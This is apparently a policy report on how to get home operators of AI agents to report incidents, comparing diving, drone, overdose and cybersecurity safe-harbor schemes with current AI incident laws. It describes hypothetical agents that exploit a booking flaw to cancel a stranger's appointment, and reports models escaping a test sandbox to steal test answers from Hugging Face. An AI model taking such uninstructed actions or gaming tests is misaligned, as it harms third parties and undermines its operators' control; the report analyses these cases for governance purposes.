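*Storytelling to Learn* (Lock, 2024), a master's thesis at Lund University, examined what keeps divers quiet. The study included a survey with 676 responses from several countries, focus groups, and interviews with two lawyers. Lock reported the main results in *What the Data Told Us* (2026), a post for The Human Diver. Divers feared lawsuits and criticism from other divers, and instructors also feared losing their certification. One instructor waited two to three years before telling a story about running low on gas. A cave diver would discuss some events with a friend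 by phone but not by text message.

In Lock's study, trust was strong within small groups and almost absent in public. Instructors worried that a lawyer could find a broken rule in an honest account. Ines has a similar problem with the sentence about not having thought through what her agent could do. The instructors' fear may be exaggerated, since both lawyers thought fuller accounts would reduce lawsuits in the long run by helping families understand what had happened.

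When asked to define "just culture," the principle behind Europe's aviation rules, 21 percent of respondents did so correctly. A quarter did not know what it meant, and 30 percent gave a definition that contradicted it, some describing it as an excuse for poor performance. If a reporting scheme relied on this phrase to reassure people who run AI agents at home, they would probably understand it no better. The respondents were volunteers, so they may have been more interested in safety than most divers. Lock runs a business that teaches safety to divers. The study collected opinions and did not measure whether anybody reported more.

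Clubs reach some people much better than others. Watson and Peddie observe that experienced divers are a minority of the diving population but appear often in the incident data, perhaps because they dive more. They may also be more likely to know about the form and feel some loyalty to the club. In contrast, one of the 12 deaths in 2024 involved a small floating compressor that pumps air down a hose, which anyone can buy online. The diver was alone and apparently had no formal training, and the club learned very little about what happened. Most people who install an agent at home are more like this diver than like a club member.

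Even a trusted club can't guarantee detailed reports. More and more of the reports BSAC receives lack basic facts such as dive depth, partly because rescue services and the press don't supply them. Sometimes the club can no longer tell whether two reports describe the same event. The problem seems to have continued in 2025, since *It Won't Be Me* (Lock, 2026) lists "thinner reports" among the themes of BSAC's report on that year.

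The Divers Alert Network (DAN), an international diving safety organization, relaunched an anonymous reporting scheme in 2021. By the time DAN published *Dive Incident Reporting System*, the scheme had collected more than 300 incidents, nearly 60 percent of them reported by the person who had the accident. DAN assures divers that a report won't affect their insurance, whereas BSAC gives notifying the insurer as a reason to report. Both approaches have attracted reports, so neither seems essential. The British Mountaineering Council (BMC) started a trial database in which volunteers review reports from climbers, rescuers and onlookers, who can ask the council not to publish their names (BMC's *Incident and Near-miss Reporting*).

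### Calling for help at an overdose

Someone who sees a friend overdose on illegal drugs may hesitate to call an ambulance because the police may come too. Good Samaritan laws try to remove this deterrent by protecting the caller, and sometimes the person who overdosed, from certain drug charges. *Using qualitative system dynamics modeling to understand overdose bystander behavior* found that every American state now has such a law in some form. Canada passed a national one in 2017.

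The protection varies widely. In Ohio it covers minor drug possession, but callers may have to get a referral for addiction treatment within 30 days and prove it. They can use the immunity only twice, and people on parole or probation cannot use it at all (*It's a last straw situation*), though they may have the most to fear from the police. Few people could work through these conditions while a friend was overdosing.

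Studies of whether these laws reduce deaths have had mixed results. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* reports that some studies found no significant effect on fatal overdoses. Deaths are an imprecise measure of whether the laws prompt more calls, though. Opioid deaths in the United States rose by 61 percent between 2019 and 2021, although nearly every state already had one of these laws. Very strong synthetic opioids had become common in those years, so a law could have prompted more calls even as deaths rose.

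Calls would be a better test, but Moallef, Choi and colleagues (2021) noted in *A drug-related Good Samaritan Law and calling emergency medical services* that few studies had examined whether the laws changed people's willingness to call. Earlier research cited in *Overdose responses among rural people who use drugs* suggests that most people who use drugs do not call when they witness an overdose. Common reasons are fear of the police and a belief that an ambulance isn't necessary. One study found that people were more likely to call from a public place than from a private home or somewhere with open drug dealing. An overdose in private is easier to keep quiet, and a police visit there may have worse consequences.

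People who know about the legal protection do seem more likely to call for help. *Lay responder naloxone access and Good Samaritan law compliance*, a postcard survey in 20 Indiana counties, found this association when it asked people about the last overdose they had witnessed. But only 75 people answered the relevant questions, and the result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048). Previous use of naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, was more clearly associated with calling (p = 0.007). People may learn about both naloxone and the law from the same local program, so contact with people they trust might matter more than knowing the law. Some callers may also have learned about the law because they had called.

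A larger survey in British Columbia, *Intention to seek emergency medical services during community overdose events*, found that 89.6 percent of about 450 people intended to call for help at a future overdose. All of them had received some education about the Canadian law, mostly through naloxone distribution programs, and there was no comparison group without that education. It is also easier to state an intention to call on a questionnaire than to call when police will come. According to the study itself, the evidence that the law had made people more willing to call is limited.

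These studies suggest that a law changes little if people don't know about it or don't believe it. They don't establish that teaching people about it would be enough. Someone may understand the law and still expect a police officer to ignore it, or worry about losing a home or custody of a child, which immunity from a possession charge would not prevent. Ines's fear of losing her email account is milder, but a prosecutor's promise wouldn't prevent that loss either.

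The overdose studies asked witnesses what they did the last time they saw an overdose, so researchers can estimate the share who came forward without knowing the total number of overdoses. The drone and diving figures don't allow such an estimate. A survey could similarly ask agent operators whether, to their knowledge, their agent had ever harmed someone, and whom they told.

### Which group do agent operators resemble?

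The table compares the groups on five features that might affect whether people report. The entries for agent operators are inferences, and several of the others are judgments based on incomplete evidence.

| Feature | Drone hobbyists | Club divers | Overdose witnesses | Home agent operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery if they stay silent | Usually low, unless another pilot sees the drone | High if rescuers come, low for near misses | Higher in public than in a private home | Very low for somebody like Ines, higher if the agent posts in public |
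| Urgency | Little once the drone is down | Little once the diver is safe | Extreme | Usually little, though some harm can still be undone |
| Community ties | Often weak | Strong in clubs and among regular partners | Often close to the victim, but wary of police | Mostly online, if any |
| Awareness of the protection | Probably low | Probably high among members | Uneven | None, since no scheme exists |
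| Visible benefit to the person | Possible waiver in the US, little in Britain | Insurer notified, better training | A friend may survive | Perhaps advice on settings |

Overdose witnesses are the weakest comparison. They call to get immediate help for somebody in front of them, often a friend, and what others might learn from the call hardly matters. They also risk arrest within minutes. By the time Ines reads the log, the stranger has already missed the appointment, and the police aren't on their way to her. If some people won't call even to save a life, it would be a mistake to expect a legal promise alone to make Ines fill in a form. But Ines has much less to fear from the police than an overdose witness does, so the mixed record of the overdose laws doesn't show that protecting her would fail.

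Drone hobbyists are the closest match to people who run AI agents. They buy a product, often use it alone, depend on software they only partly understand, and can usually walk away from a mistake. Among the NASA reports that Hooey analyzed, 58 percent involved a person flying without a crew. An aviation authority registers drone flyers and sets a safety test, which gives it a chance to mention the reporting form. Nobody registers or tests agent operators, so they are probably even less likely to report.

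Divers are less like her, but they show what might raise reporting above the level among drone flyers. A diver usually has a partner who saw what happened, an instructor who can mention the form, and a club that changes its courses in response. DAN's *A Culture of Active Risk Management* argues that divers should first build a habit of open discussion in clubs and groups of regular partners, because nobody can quickly change the whole sport. Operators who already swap advice about agents online might do something similar. An online group offers weaker trust, though, since a cave diver who won't put a story in a text message would be unlikely to post it to thousands of strangers. The diving evidence also can't separate the effect of community from that of insurance, injuries or 60 years of habit.

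The drone figures give a rough idea of how many reports to expect without any of this. If all 114,000 accounts that had starred OpenClaw by early 2026 belonged to home operators, which is certainly an overestimate, they would send between three and eight reports a year at the rate of American drone hobbyists. The true number could be higher, because an agent that runs day and night may cause many more incidents than a drone flown only occasionally. But for a scheme to receive 100 reports a year from a group of that size, its members would have to report at least 13 times as often as the drone hobbyists do.

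## What have cybersecurity safe harbors achieved?

Many security researchers work alone, as drone hobbyists do, and for decades they risked a lawsuit or prosecution if they told a company about a security flaw in its software. Governments and companies have since promised some of them protection. These promises have given careful researchers clearer rules, but there is little evidence of how many extra reports have resulted. Most of the promises would not cover Ines.

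People use "safe harbor" for two kinds of protection. A *research safe harbor* protects people who look for security flaws from penalties for the methods they use. A student who gets into a hospital's server to show that it is insecure needs this protection. An *information-sharing law* protects people from penalties for telling others about an attack or a flaw. A hospital that tells other hospitals how thieves stole its records needs this kind of law, but the law won't protect it if patients sue over the theft.

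### Permission to look for flaws

In May 2022 the Department of Justice announced that federal prosecutors should not charge people under the CFAA, the main American hacking statute, for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. Looking for flaws to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify, even if the person calls it research. Prosecutors must also consult the department's computer-crime specialists before bringing any CFAA charge.

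The Justice Department's charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) binds only federal prosecutors. It doesn't affect civil lawsuits under the Act, as JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* points out, and it doesn't stop a state from prosecuting under its own hacking law. The department could also withdraw the policy without asking Congress.

The department's separate requirement that prosecutors be ready to prove awareness would help Ines more, because it applies to every defendant, not only researchers.

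Hacking laws forbid access without permission, so a company can make a test of its own systems lawful by permitting it in advance, which prosecutors can't do. HackerOne runs programs through which companies receive reports of security flaws. Its *Safe Harbor FAQ* advises every such company to declare that it considers good-faith research authorized and will not take legal action over it. This declaration can protect researchers from the civil claims that the Justice Department's policy leaves open, but only from claims by the company that makes it.

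How well a safe harbor protects researchers depends heavily on its wording. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher relying on such a clause would have to trust the company to judge fairly just after receiving an embarrassing report.

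Belgium has written the protection into law. Under its cybersecurity act of April 2024, which built on a similar rule from 2023, anyone may look for flaws in an organization's systems without asking first, although some sensitive bodies, such as the police and intelligence services, must agree beforehand. The conditions are that the researcher

- has no intent to defraud or cause harm
- sends a short notice to the organization and the national cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of finding the flaw, and a full report within 72 hours
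- does no more than is necessary and proportionate to check that the flaw exists and report it
- does not publish the flaw without the agency's consent.

A researcher who meets the conditions in Belgium's safe harbor law does not commit an offense under the country's main hacking provisions, even if the organization has no disclosure program and would have preferred that no one test its systems. The law cannot bind prosecutors in other countries, so a researcher could still face charges in the United States if a Belgian company's server is in Ohio.

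### Britain's narrower plan

British researchers have no comparable defense. The government announced in May 2026 that it would amend the Computer Misuse Act, but people briefed on the details told The Record (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*) that the new defense would cover only scanning internet-connected systems from outside for weaknesses. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness, without confirming that it was real, although system owners usually want proof before they act.

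Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council could use the defense. That is about 300 people, or 0.4 percent of the country's cybersecurity workforce. They would have to carry out the tests personally, and the plan did not address whether a test by an AI agent would count. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, warned that tying protection to professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act."

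These details come from unnamed sources, and the Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal. In the summer of 2026, the government still expected to make the change through a forthcoming National Security Bill, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*. The government reportedly fears that criminals would use a broad defense to avoid prosecution. Industry groups respond that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States have less restrictive rules, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result.

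Even if Parliament passed a much more generous version, it would probably not help people like Ines. She has no accreditation and wasn't scanning anything, and a rule that requires people to test in person excludes almost everything an agent does.

### From security flaws to AI flaws

A researcher who gets a chatbot to write racist abuse has found a flaw but has not necessarily broken into anything, so it is unclear whether rules written for security research apply. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the Justice Department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research."

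AI companies can also punish researchers quickly, without going to court, by closing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven AI developers and found that their terms of service prohibited much of the testing that had exposed flaws in their models. They knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. In the case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarized existing work, without warning or explanation. The artist lost the subscription fee each time and had difficulty opening a new account because the company blocked credit cards and email addresses.

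Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's disclosure rules. The company would treat their work as authorized under the CFAA and waive any terms of service that prohibit it. If somebody else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

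The second commitment, a *technical safe harbor*, protects accounts. A company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, let researchers appeal suspensions, and reverse wrongful ones. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, so that companies wouldn't be choosing their own critics. Alternatively, an independent body could review suspensions afterwards. Ines also fears losing an account more than a fine, and of the proposals here, only this one addresses that fear directly.

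In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had opened to testing. They would report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. They would avoid disrupting systems, destroying data or intentionally using others' information. If they came across any by accident, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

Unlike the British plan, these protections would depend on what a researcher did rather than who they were, so an amateur could qualify as easily as a professor. The proposal would not protect anyone from criminal charges, because a company cannot waive those. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments address criminal liability separately, through legislation or a policy like the Justice Department's.

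*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by Longpre and many of the same researchers, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programs that cover more than security, and a shared system for sending a report to every company whose product might have the same flaw. The shared system would also be useful to people like Ines, because an agent's mistake may involve a model from one company, a framework from another project and a booking site with no connection to either.

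Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper, though Longpre and colleagues still thought its scope was ambiguous. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties make claims against them. They can show that they have adopted it with a banner on their HackerOne page.

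The announcement did not name any company that had adopted the framework. HackerOne listed Anthropic as a customer, but CyberScoop reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had generally kept tighter control of their research programs. Anthropic's disclosure policy, for example, covers testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and allows only the steps needed to prove it exists. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network and decides what work to offer them.

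HackerOne's safe harbor applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If Anthropic adopted it, a researcher who tested Claude would be covered, but Ines would not be if her Claude-based agent cancelled an appointment on a clinic's website, because the clinic hasn't promised anything.

### Protection for telling others

The United States has two laws meant to get people to share information about cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages them to do so voluntarily. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 adds a duty to report, as JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* explains. Under the 2022 act, organizations that run critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, will have to report substantial incidents to the government's cybersecurity agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within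 24 hours, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

The table compares what the two statutes offer to someone who reports.

| | 2015 act | 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any "private entity," which the act defines to include "any person" | Critical-infrastructure organizations, plus other "entities" that report voluntarily |
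| What it covers | Technical information about threats and flaws, and ways to defend against them | Reports of cyber incidents and ransom payments |
| Can someone sue over the act of reporting? | No, if the reporter follows the act's rules | No, if the report follows the law's rules |
| Can the report be evidence in court? | The act has no general rule against it | No, and neither can drafts written solely for the report |
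| Can prosecutors use it in a hacking case? | Yes | To investigate, but not as evidence at trial |
| Position in late 2026 | In force until December 11 | Passed, but mandatory reporting awaits a final rule |

A private individual can therefore use the 2015 act, at least in principle. If Ines's agent found a security flaw in a booking system and she emailed the software company a description of it, the company should not be able to sue her for sending the email, but it could still sue her over anything the agent did while finding the flaw.

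The 2015 act protects much less of what Ines might confess. It covers information needed to describe a threat or flaw, such as "the site lets any user cancel any booking." It probably doesn't cover statements about her own conduct, such as "I gave the agent my password and went to bed." Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* lists protections against public disclosure, loss of legal privilege and regulatory use, but legal privilege means little to someone who has never spoken to a lawyer. The act also specifically allows the government to use shared information to prosecute offenses under the CFAA, the statute she would worry about most.

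The 2022 law is closer to what Ines needs. It includes a use restriction, so the clinic's lawyer could not quote her report in court but could still demand the agent's log. The restriction also covers voluntary reports, so it is not limited to operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. It is unclear whether a private individual counts as an "entity," and whether the agency would want a report about one cancelled appointment.

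Neither law is a secure foundation at the moment. The 2015 act expired at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November and has since kept it in force through short extensions, the latest of which lasts until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035. The main obstacle is that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

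The 2022 law is not set to expire, but the duty to report cannot begin until the cybersecurity agency issues its final rule. The agency had hoped to finish the rule in September 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it was still waiting for White House review on November 10. The law's effect on reporting is therefore still unknown more than four years after Congress passed it.

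### Have the protections produced more reports?

In November 2020, a survey by the CyberUp Campaign, which wants to reform the Computer Misuse Act, found that 80 percent of British security professionals were worried about being prosecuted for doing their jobs, according to Computer Weekly. The campaign had an interest in finding widespread worry, and people who worry about prosecution may still do the work.

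An American survey from 2016 suggests that many researchers report flaws despite the legal risk. A working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked several hundred researchers how they disclosed flaws. Sixty percent cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company, but 92 percent said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder gives the company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Researchers who had given up on disclosure were probably underrepresented, since the respondents were people willing to answer a survey about it.

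Longpre and colleagues describe subtler effects in AI research. Some researchers avoided the most sensitive problems or shared their findings only with close contacts. Others waited to see what happened to the first person who published. These observations came from informal discussions among the team and their colleagues, and the team acknowledges that this leaves out people whom legal risk had deterred from safety research altogether. The observations are good evidence that the problem exists, but they can't establish how large it is.

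As with Denmark's air traffic controllers, counting reports before and after a protection begins doesn't separate the protection's effect from that of other changes made at the same time. In November 2016 the US Defense Department gave the public a legal way to report flaws in its websites, and by March 2024 it had processed 50,000 reports. It had no such channel before, so the count started near zero. The department simultaneously introduced an address for reports, staff to read them and a promise not to pursue the sender. A researcher who had nowhere to send a report in 2015 might not have needed the promise. Later counts are even harder to interpret because people can now use AI to produce large numbers of worthless reports.

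Legal protection alone was not enough to sustain information sharing under the 2015 act. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. The legal protection did not change during that period, but sharing fell partly because a major contributor stopped taking part.

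The act's protection lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and then returned unchanged. Comparing what companies shared before, during and after the lapse might show how much the law mattered to them. This would be a weak test, because companies could have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the law, or stopped because their lawyers needed time to assess the change.

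Even a perfect count of prosecutions would reveal little about the effect of the Justice Department's policy, because prosecutors seldom charged well-meaning researchers before 2022. According to JD Supra's commentary, it is unclear how far the policy changed their approach. Its main effect may be to reassure researchers enough to attempt work they would otherwise have avoided. Nobody can count that work directly, but someone could survey researchers about which projects they had abandoned and why.

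None of this evidence isolates the effect of a safe harbor on the number of reports. It is reasonable to think that safe harbors help, because researchers describe legal risk as an obstacle and the protections reduce it. But designers of a scheme for agent operators can't use the cybersecurity evidence to estimate how much reporting would increase.

### Two people report the same flaw

Suppose a clinic's booking software has a flaw that lets any patient cancel any appointment by changing a number in the web address. The software's maker has a disclosure program with a good safe-harbor clause.

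Leila, a security researcher, reads the program's rules and opens two patient accounts. She books an appointment with one and finds she can cancel it from the other. She stops there, reports the flaw the same day and agrees not to disclose it for 90 days.

On the same day, Ines asks her agent to get her an earlier appointment. The clinic is full, so the agent looks for another way. It finds the flaw, cancels a stranger's appointment and books the slot for Ines. Unlike using the cancellation link in the misdirected email, this looks like breaking in. Andrew's agent did something similar at the gym. Ines reads the log that evening, is horrified, and emails the company a description of the flaw that is as useful as Leila's.

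| Typical condition | Leila | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Accesses the system only to test or fix it | Yes | No, the agent wanted an appointment |
| Avoids harming others or using their data | Yes, she cancels only her own booking | No, a stranger loses an appointment |
| Does no more than is needed to prove the flaw | Yes, she stops after one test | No, the agent takes the slot |
| Follows the program's rules | Yes, she read them first | No, she didn't know they existed |
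| Reports promptly | Yes, within hours | Yes, within hours of reading the log |
| Keeps the flaw confidential while the company fixes it | Yes | Yes, if she chooses to |

Ines meets only the conditions about what happens after the discovery. The others concern the access itself, and she had no chance to meet them because she didn't know it was happening. A research safe harbor tells Leila in advance what she may do, so she can plan her test to stay within the limits. Ines needs protection for access that was already over when she learned about it.

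Ines's best defense to a hacking charge is that she didn't intend the access. She can't easily argue that and also meet the purpose condition in the Justice Department's research policy, which protects people who intended the access for a good reason. Belgium's law is more forgiving because it requires only that the person had no intent to defraud or cause harm, which is true of Ines. She would fail a later condition, though, because checking that a flaw exists doesn't require canceling a stranger's appointment.

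There are good reasons not to relax these conditions. If a safe harbor dropped the requirement about purpose, a person could send an agent to break into a rival's booking system, then report the flaw and claim that the agent's behavior was a surprise. If it dropped the requirement to avoid harm, the software company would give up claims over damage to its customers' patients in exchange for a bug report. Companies offer safe harbors because careful testing does them little harm, and that reason doesn't extend to an agent that cancels real appointments, even if its operator regrets it.

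The software company also can't make promises on behalf of everyone involved. Its clause would stop it from suing Leila, and nobody else has much reason to sue her because she harmed nobody. If it made an exception and forgave Ines, the clinic could still bar her from booking and the stranger could still claim compensation. A technical safe harbor at the model provider wouldn't protect Ines's account either, because it covers research into the provider's own systems.

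On Friday, Ines could follow Leila's example by opening two accounts and repeating the cancellation under the program's rules to help the company reproduce the flaw. The clause would then cover Friday's test but not what her agent did on Thursday, and the company would probably first ask how she had known where to look.

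## What do AI incident rules offer an individual today?

None of the main AI incident rules would require Ines to report the cancelled appointment or clearly protect her if she did. Most are meant for *frontier developers*, the companies that train the largest AI models, but a private person can use a few of the reporting channels. The table compares the main laws, guidance and voluntary schemes as of December 2026.

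| Regime | Who must report | Who may report | What counts | What protects the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Any member of the public | Mostly deaths, injuries and catastrophes | Exemption from public records requests; job protection for some developers' staff |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Developers are the intended reporters | Essentially the same as in California | Nothing aimed at private operators |
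| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models; sellers and professional users of high-risk systems | Anyone may complain about a suspected breach of the Act | Serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Whistleblower law, for people who learn of a breach through work |
| US guidance of October 2026 | Nobody | Organizations that train, test or deploy advanced agents | Control incidents and near misses | None, since voluntary guidance cannot create immunity |
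| White House advice of November 2026 | Nobody | AI companies | "Critical" incidents | Reportedly, limits on penalties from federal regulators for 12 months |
| SAFE (draft) | Members | Organizations and independent researchers that take part | Unauthorized access, breaches of confidential information, some near misses | Confidentiality |
| AI Incident Database | Nobody | Anyone | Harm or near harm involving AI | Submitters can leave out their names |

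### California's form for the public

Under SB 53, which California passed in 2025, the state's Office of Emergency Services must give both developers and members of the public a way to report a "critical safety incident." A report has to include the date, a short description, and the reasons why the incident qualifies. Ines would struggle with the reasons, because the law recognizes only four kinds of critical safety incident:

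- theft or modification of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or unauthorized access to them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, such as an unsupervised cyberattack by a model that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
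- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A lost physiotherapy slot is none of these. If the agent had instead cancelled a stranger's dialysis session and the stranger had ended up in the hospital, Ines could try to report a loss of control, but she would have to argue that an agent following a badly worded instruction was out of control. She would also need to know how much computing was used to train its model, because the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The incident would not count if a small open-weight model on her laptop had cancelled the session, even though the patient would be just as ill.

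The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. SB 53 exempts both kinds of report from public records requests, so nobody could obtain Ines's report the way somebody obtained Danish pilots' reports in 1997. But the law gives her no use restriction, penalty waiver or civil immunity. The office and the attorney general may also pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The law protects some employees of frontier developers from retaliation when they raise safety concerns, but Ines has no employer who could retaliate.

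In the dialysis case, Ines might achieve more by writing to the model provider. A frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, as Fischer and Presta explain in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. Ines could supply the facts that trigger this duty, but the company could also respond by closing her account.

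New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. They give developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, but Fischer and Presta note that they define an incident in essentially the same way as California does. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 was broader. It could cover a frontier model that acted autonomously without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm," which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Neither version would have covered a physiotherapy appointment, so a public reporting form in New York or Illinois would be of little use to Ines.

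### Europe exempts personal use

Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, require companies that sell them to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Businesses that use these systems have to inform the seller. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone most of them.

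A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes this definition broader than California's. If five weeks without treatment had left the stranger unable to walk, the cancellation might well qualify. Ines still wouldn't have to report it, because the Act's obligations for people who use AI do not apply to individuals engaged in "purely personal non-professional activity," which clearly includes tidying her own calendar.

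The exemption depends on what the agent is for. If Ines were a self-employed physiotherapist whose agent managed her patients' bookings, she would be using it professionally and the exemption would not apply. She would probably still have no duty to report, because an ordinary calendar agent is not a high-risk system. MJ Rathbun's operator is harder to classify. Running an agent as a social experiment sounds personal, but the agent submitted code to a library that many businesses use.

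The exemption from the duty to report also doesn't protect people who report voluntarily. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the Act, and EU whistleblower law can protect people who report breaches they learned about through their work. But Ines would be reporting her own mistake, which probably didn't breach the Act and had nothing to do with her job. The exemption doesn't affect the stranger's right to sue her either.

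### An event that tested the thresholds

The Hugging Face break-in began when OpenAI was testing two models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from real systems. The models escaped and used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take the test's answers from Hugging Face's servers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

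*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. This is a plausible reading of SB 53. Nobody appears to have been hurt, and stealing test answers falls far short of a billion dollars in damage. The closest category, deceiving the developer, also requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta found that none of the known cases in which agents escaped their tests had clearly met California's definition.

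OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, although it is unclear whether the Act required it to. Breaking into a company's servers to steal test answers does not obviously cause any of the harms on the Act's list. The European Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

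*Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters article, reports that no federal law makes AI developers disclose dangerous behavior in general. A company that sees something alarming in a test may therefore have no clear duty to tell anyone outside. General business rules do cover some AI incidents. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people whose personal information leaks in certain kinds of data breach.

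If this break-in fell below California's threshold, incidents at home will almost never reach it. An event can also be too minor for mandatory reporting but serious enough for a lawsuit, as when California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November. In Europe, OpenAI reported the break-in, though it may not have had to, and then faced an investigation. The report did not necessarily prompt the investigation, since OpenAI had also disclosed the break-in publicly and the AI Office might have investigated anyway, but a frightened operator might still conclude that reporting invites investigation.

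### Incidents where an agent exceeds its instructions

The most useful official definition for agents run at home comes from federal guidance for large companies. The government's standards institute (NIST), electronic intelligence agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agency (CISA) wrote the guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and the guidance covers agents that already exist. It sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents.

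The guidance *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise explicit or implicit limits its operator has set, either to define the task or to keep humans in charge. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An event can be a control incident even if no outsider is harmed. A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

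These definitions focus on the agent's behavior, not the size of the harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, with the usual cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. If someone had hidden instructions in the clinic's email to trick Ines's agent, the agencies would attribute the event to the attacker's instructions and would not call it a control incident.

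It is hard to say whether Ines directed the agent to cancel the appointment. She told it to clear anything that clashed, and it did. But she could argue that her request had an implicit limit, because "tidy my calendar" doesn't normally include other people's medical care. NSA's press release about the guidance describes control incidents as actions "outside of the user's intent," which would fit her case better, since she never intended to cancel a stranger's treatment. This difference in wording could matter to many operators, because people's instructions to agents are often broader than their intentions.

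Andrew's case depends on the disputed order of events at the gym. If the agent cancelled the other member's place before Andrew asked to move up, it acted without instructions, and this was probably a control incident. If he had already asked for first place, one could argue that he had directed the cancellation. If the operator's story in the MJ Rathbun case is true, nobody ordered an attack, and the case looks like a control incident. An investigator would need the operator's messages and files to classify any of the three cases.

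The guidance is primarily for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It says it may also apply to those who deploy such agents, and NSA encourages all organizations that use the technology to adopt the guidance. A private person could follow some of the advice. Hoefer lists preserving evidence, reconstructing what the agent did and keeping logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Ines could at least copy her log and memory files to a drive that the agent can't reach. She could hardly be expected to run the recommended monitoring or write a formal root-cause analysis.

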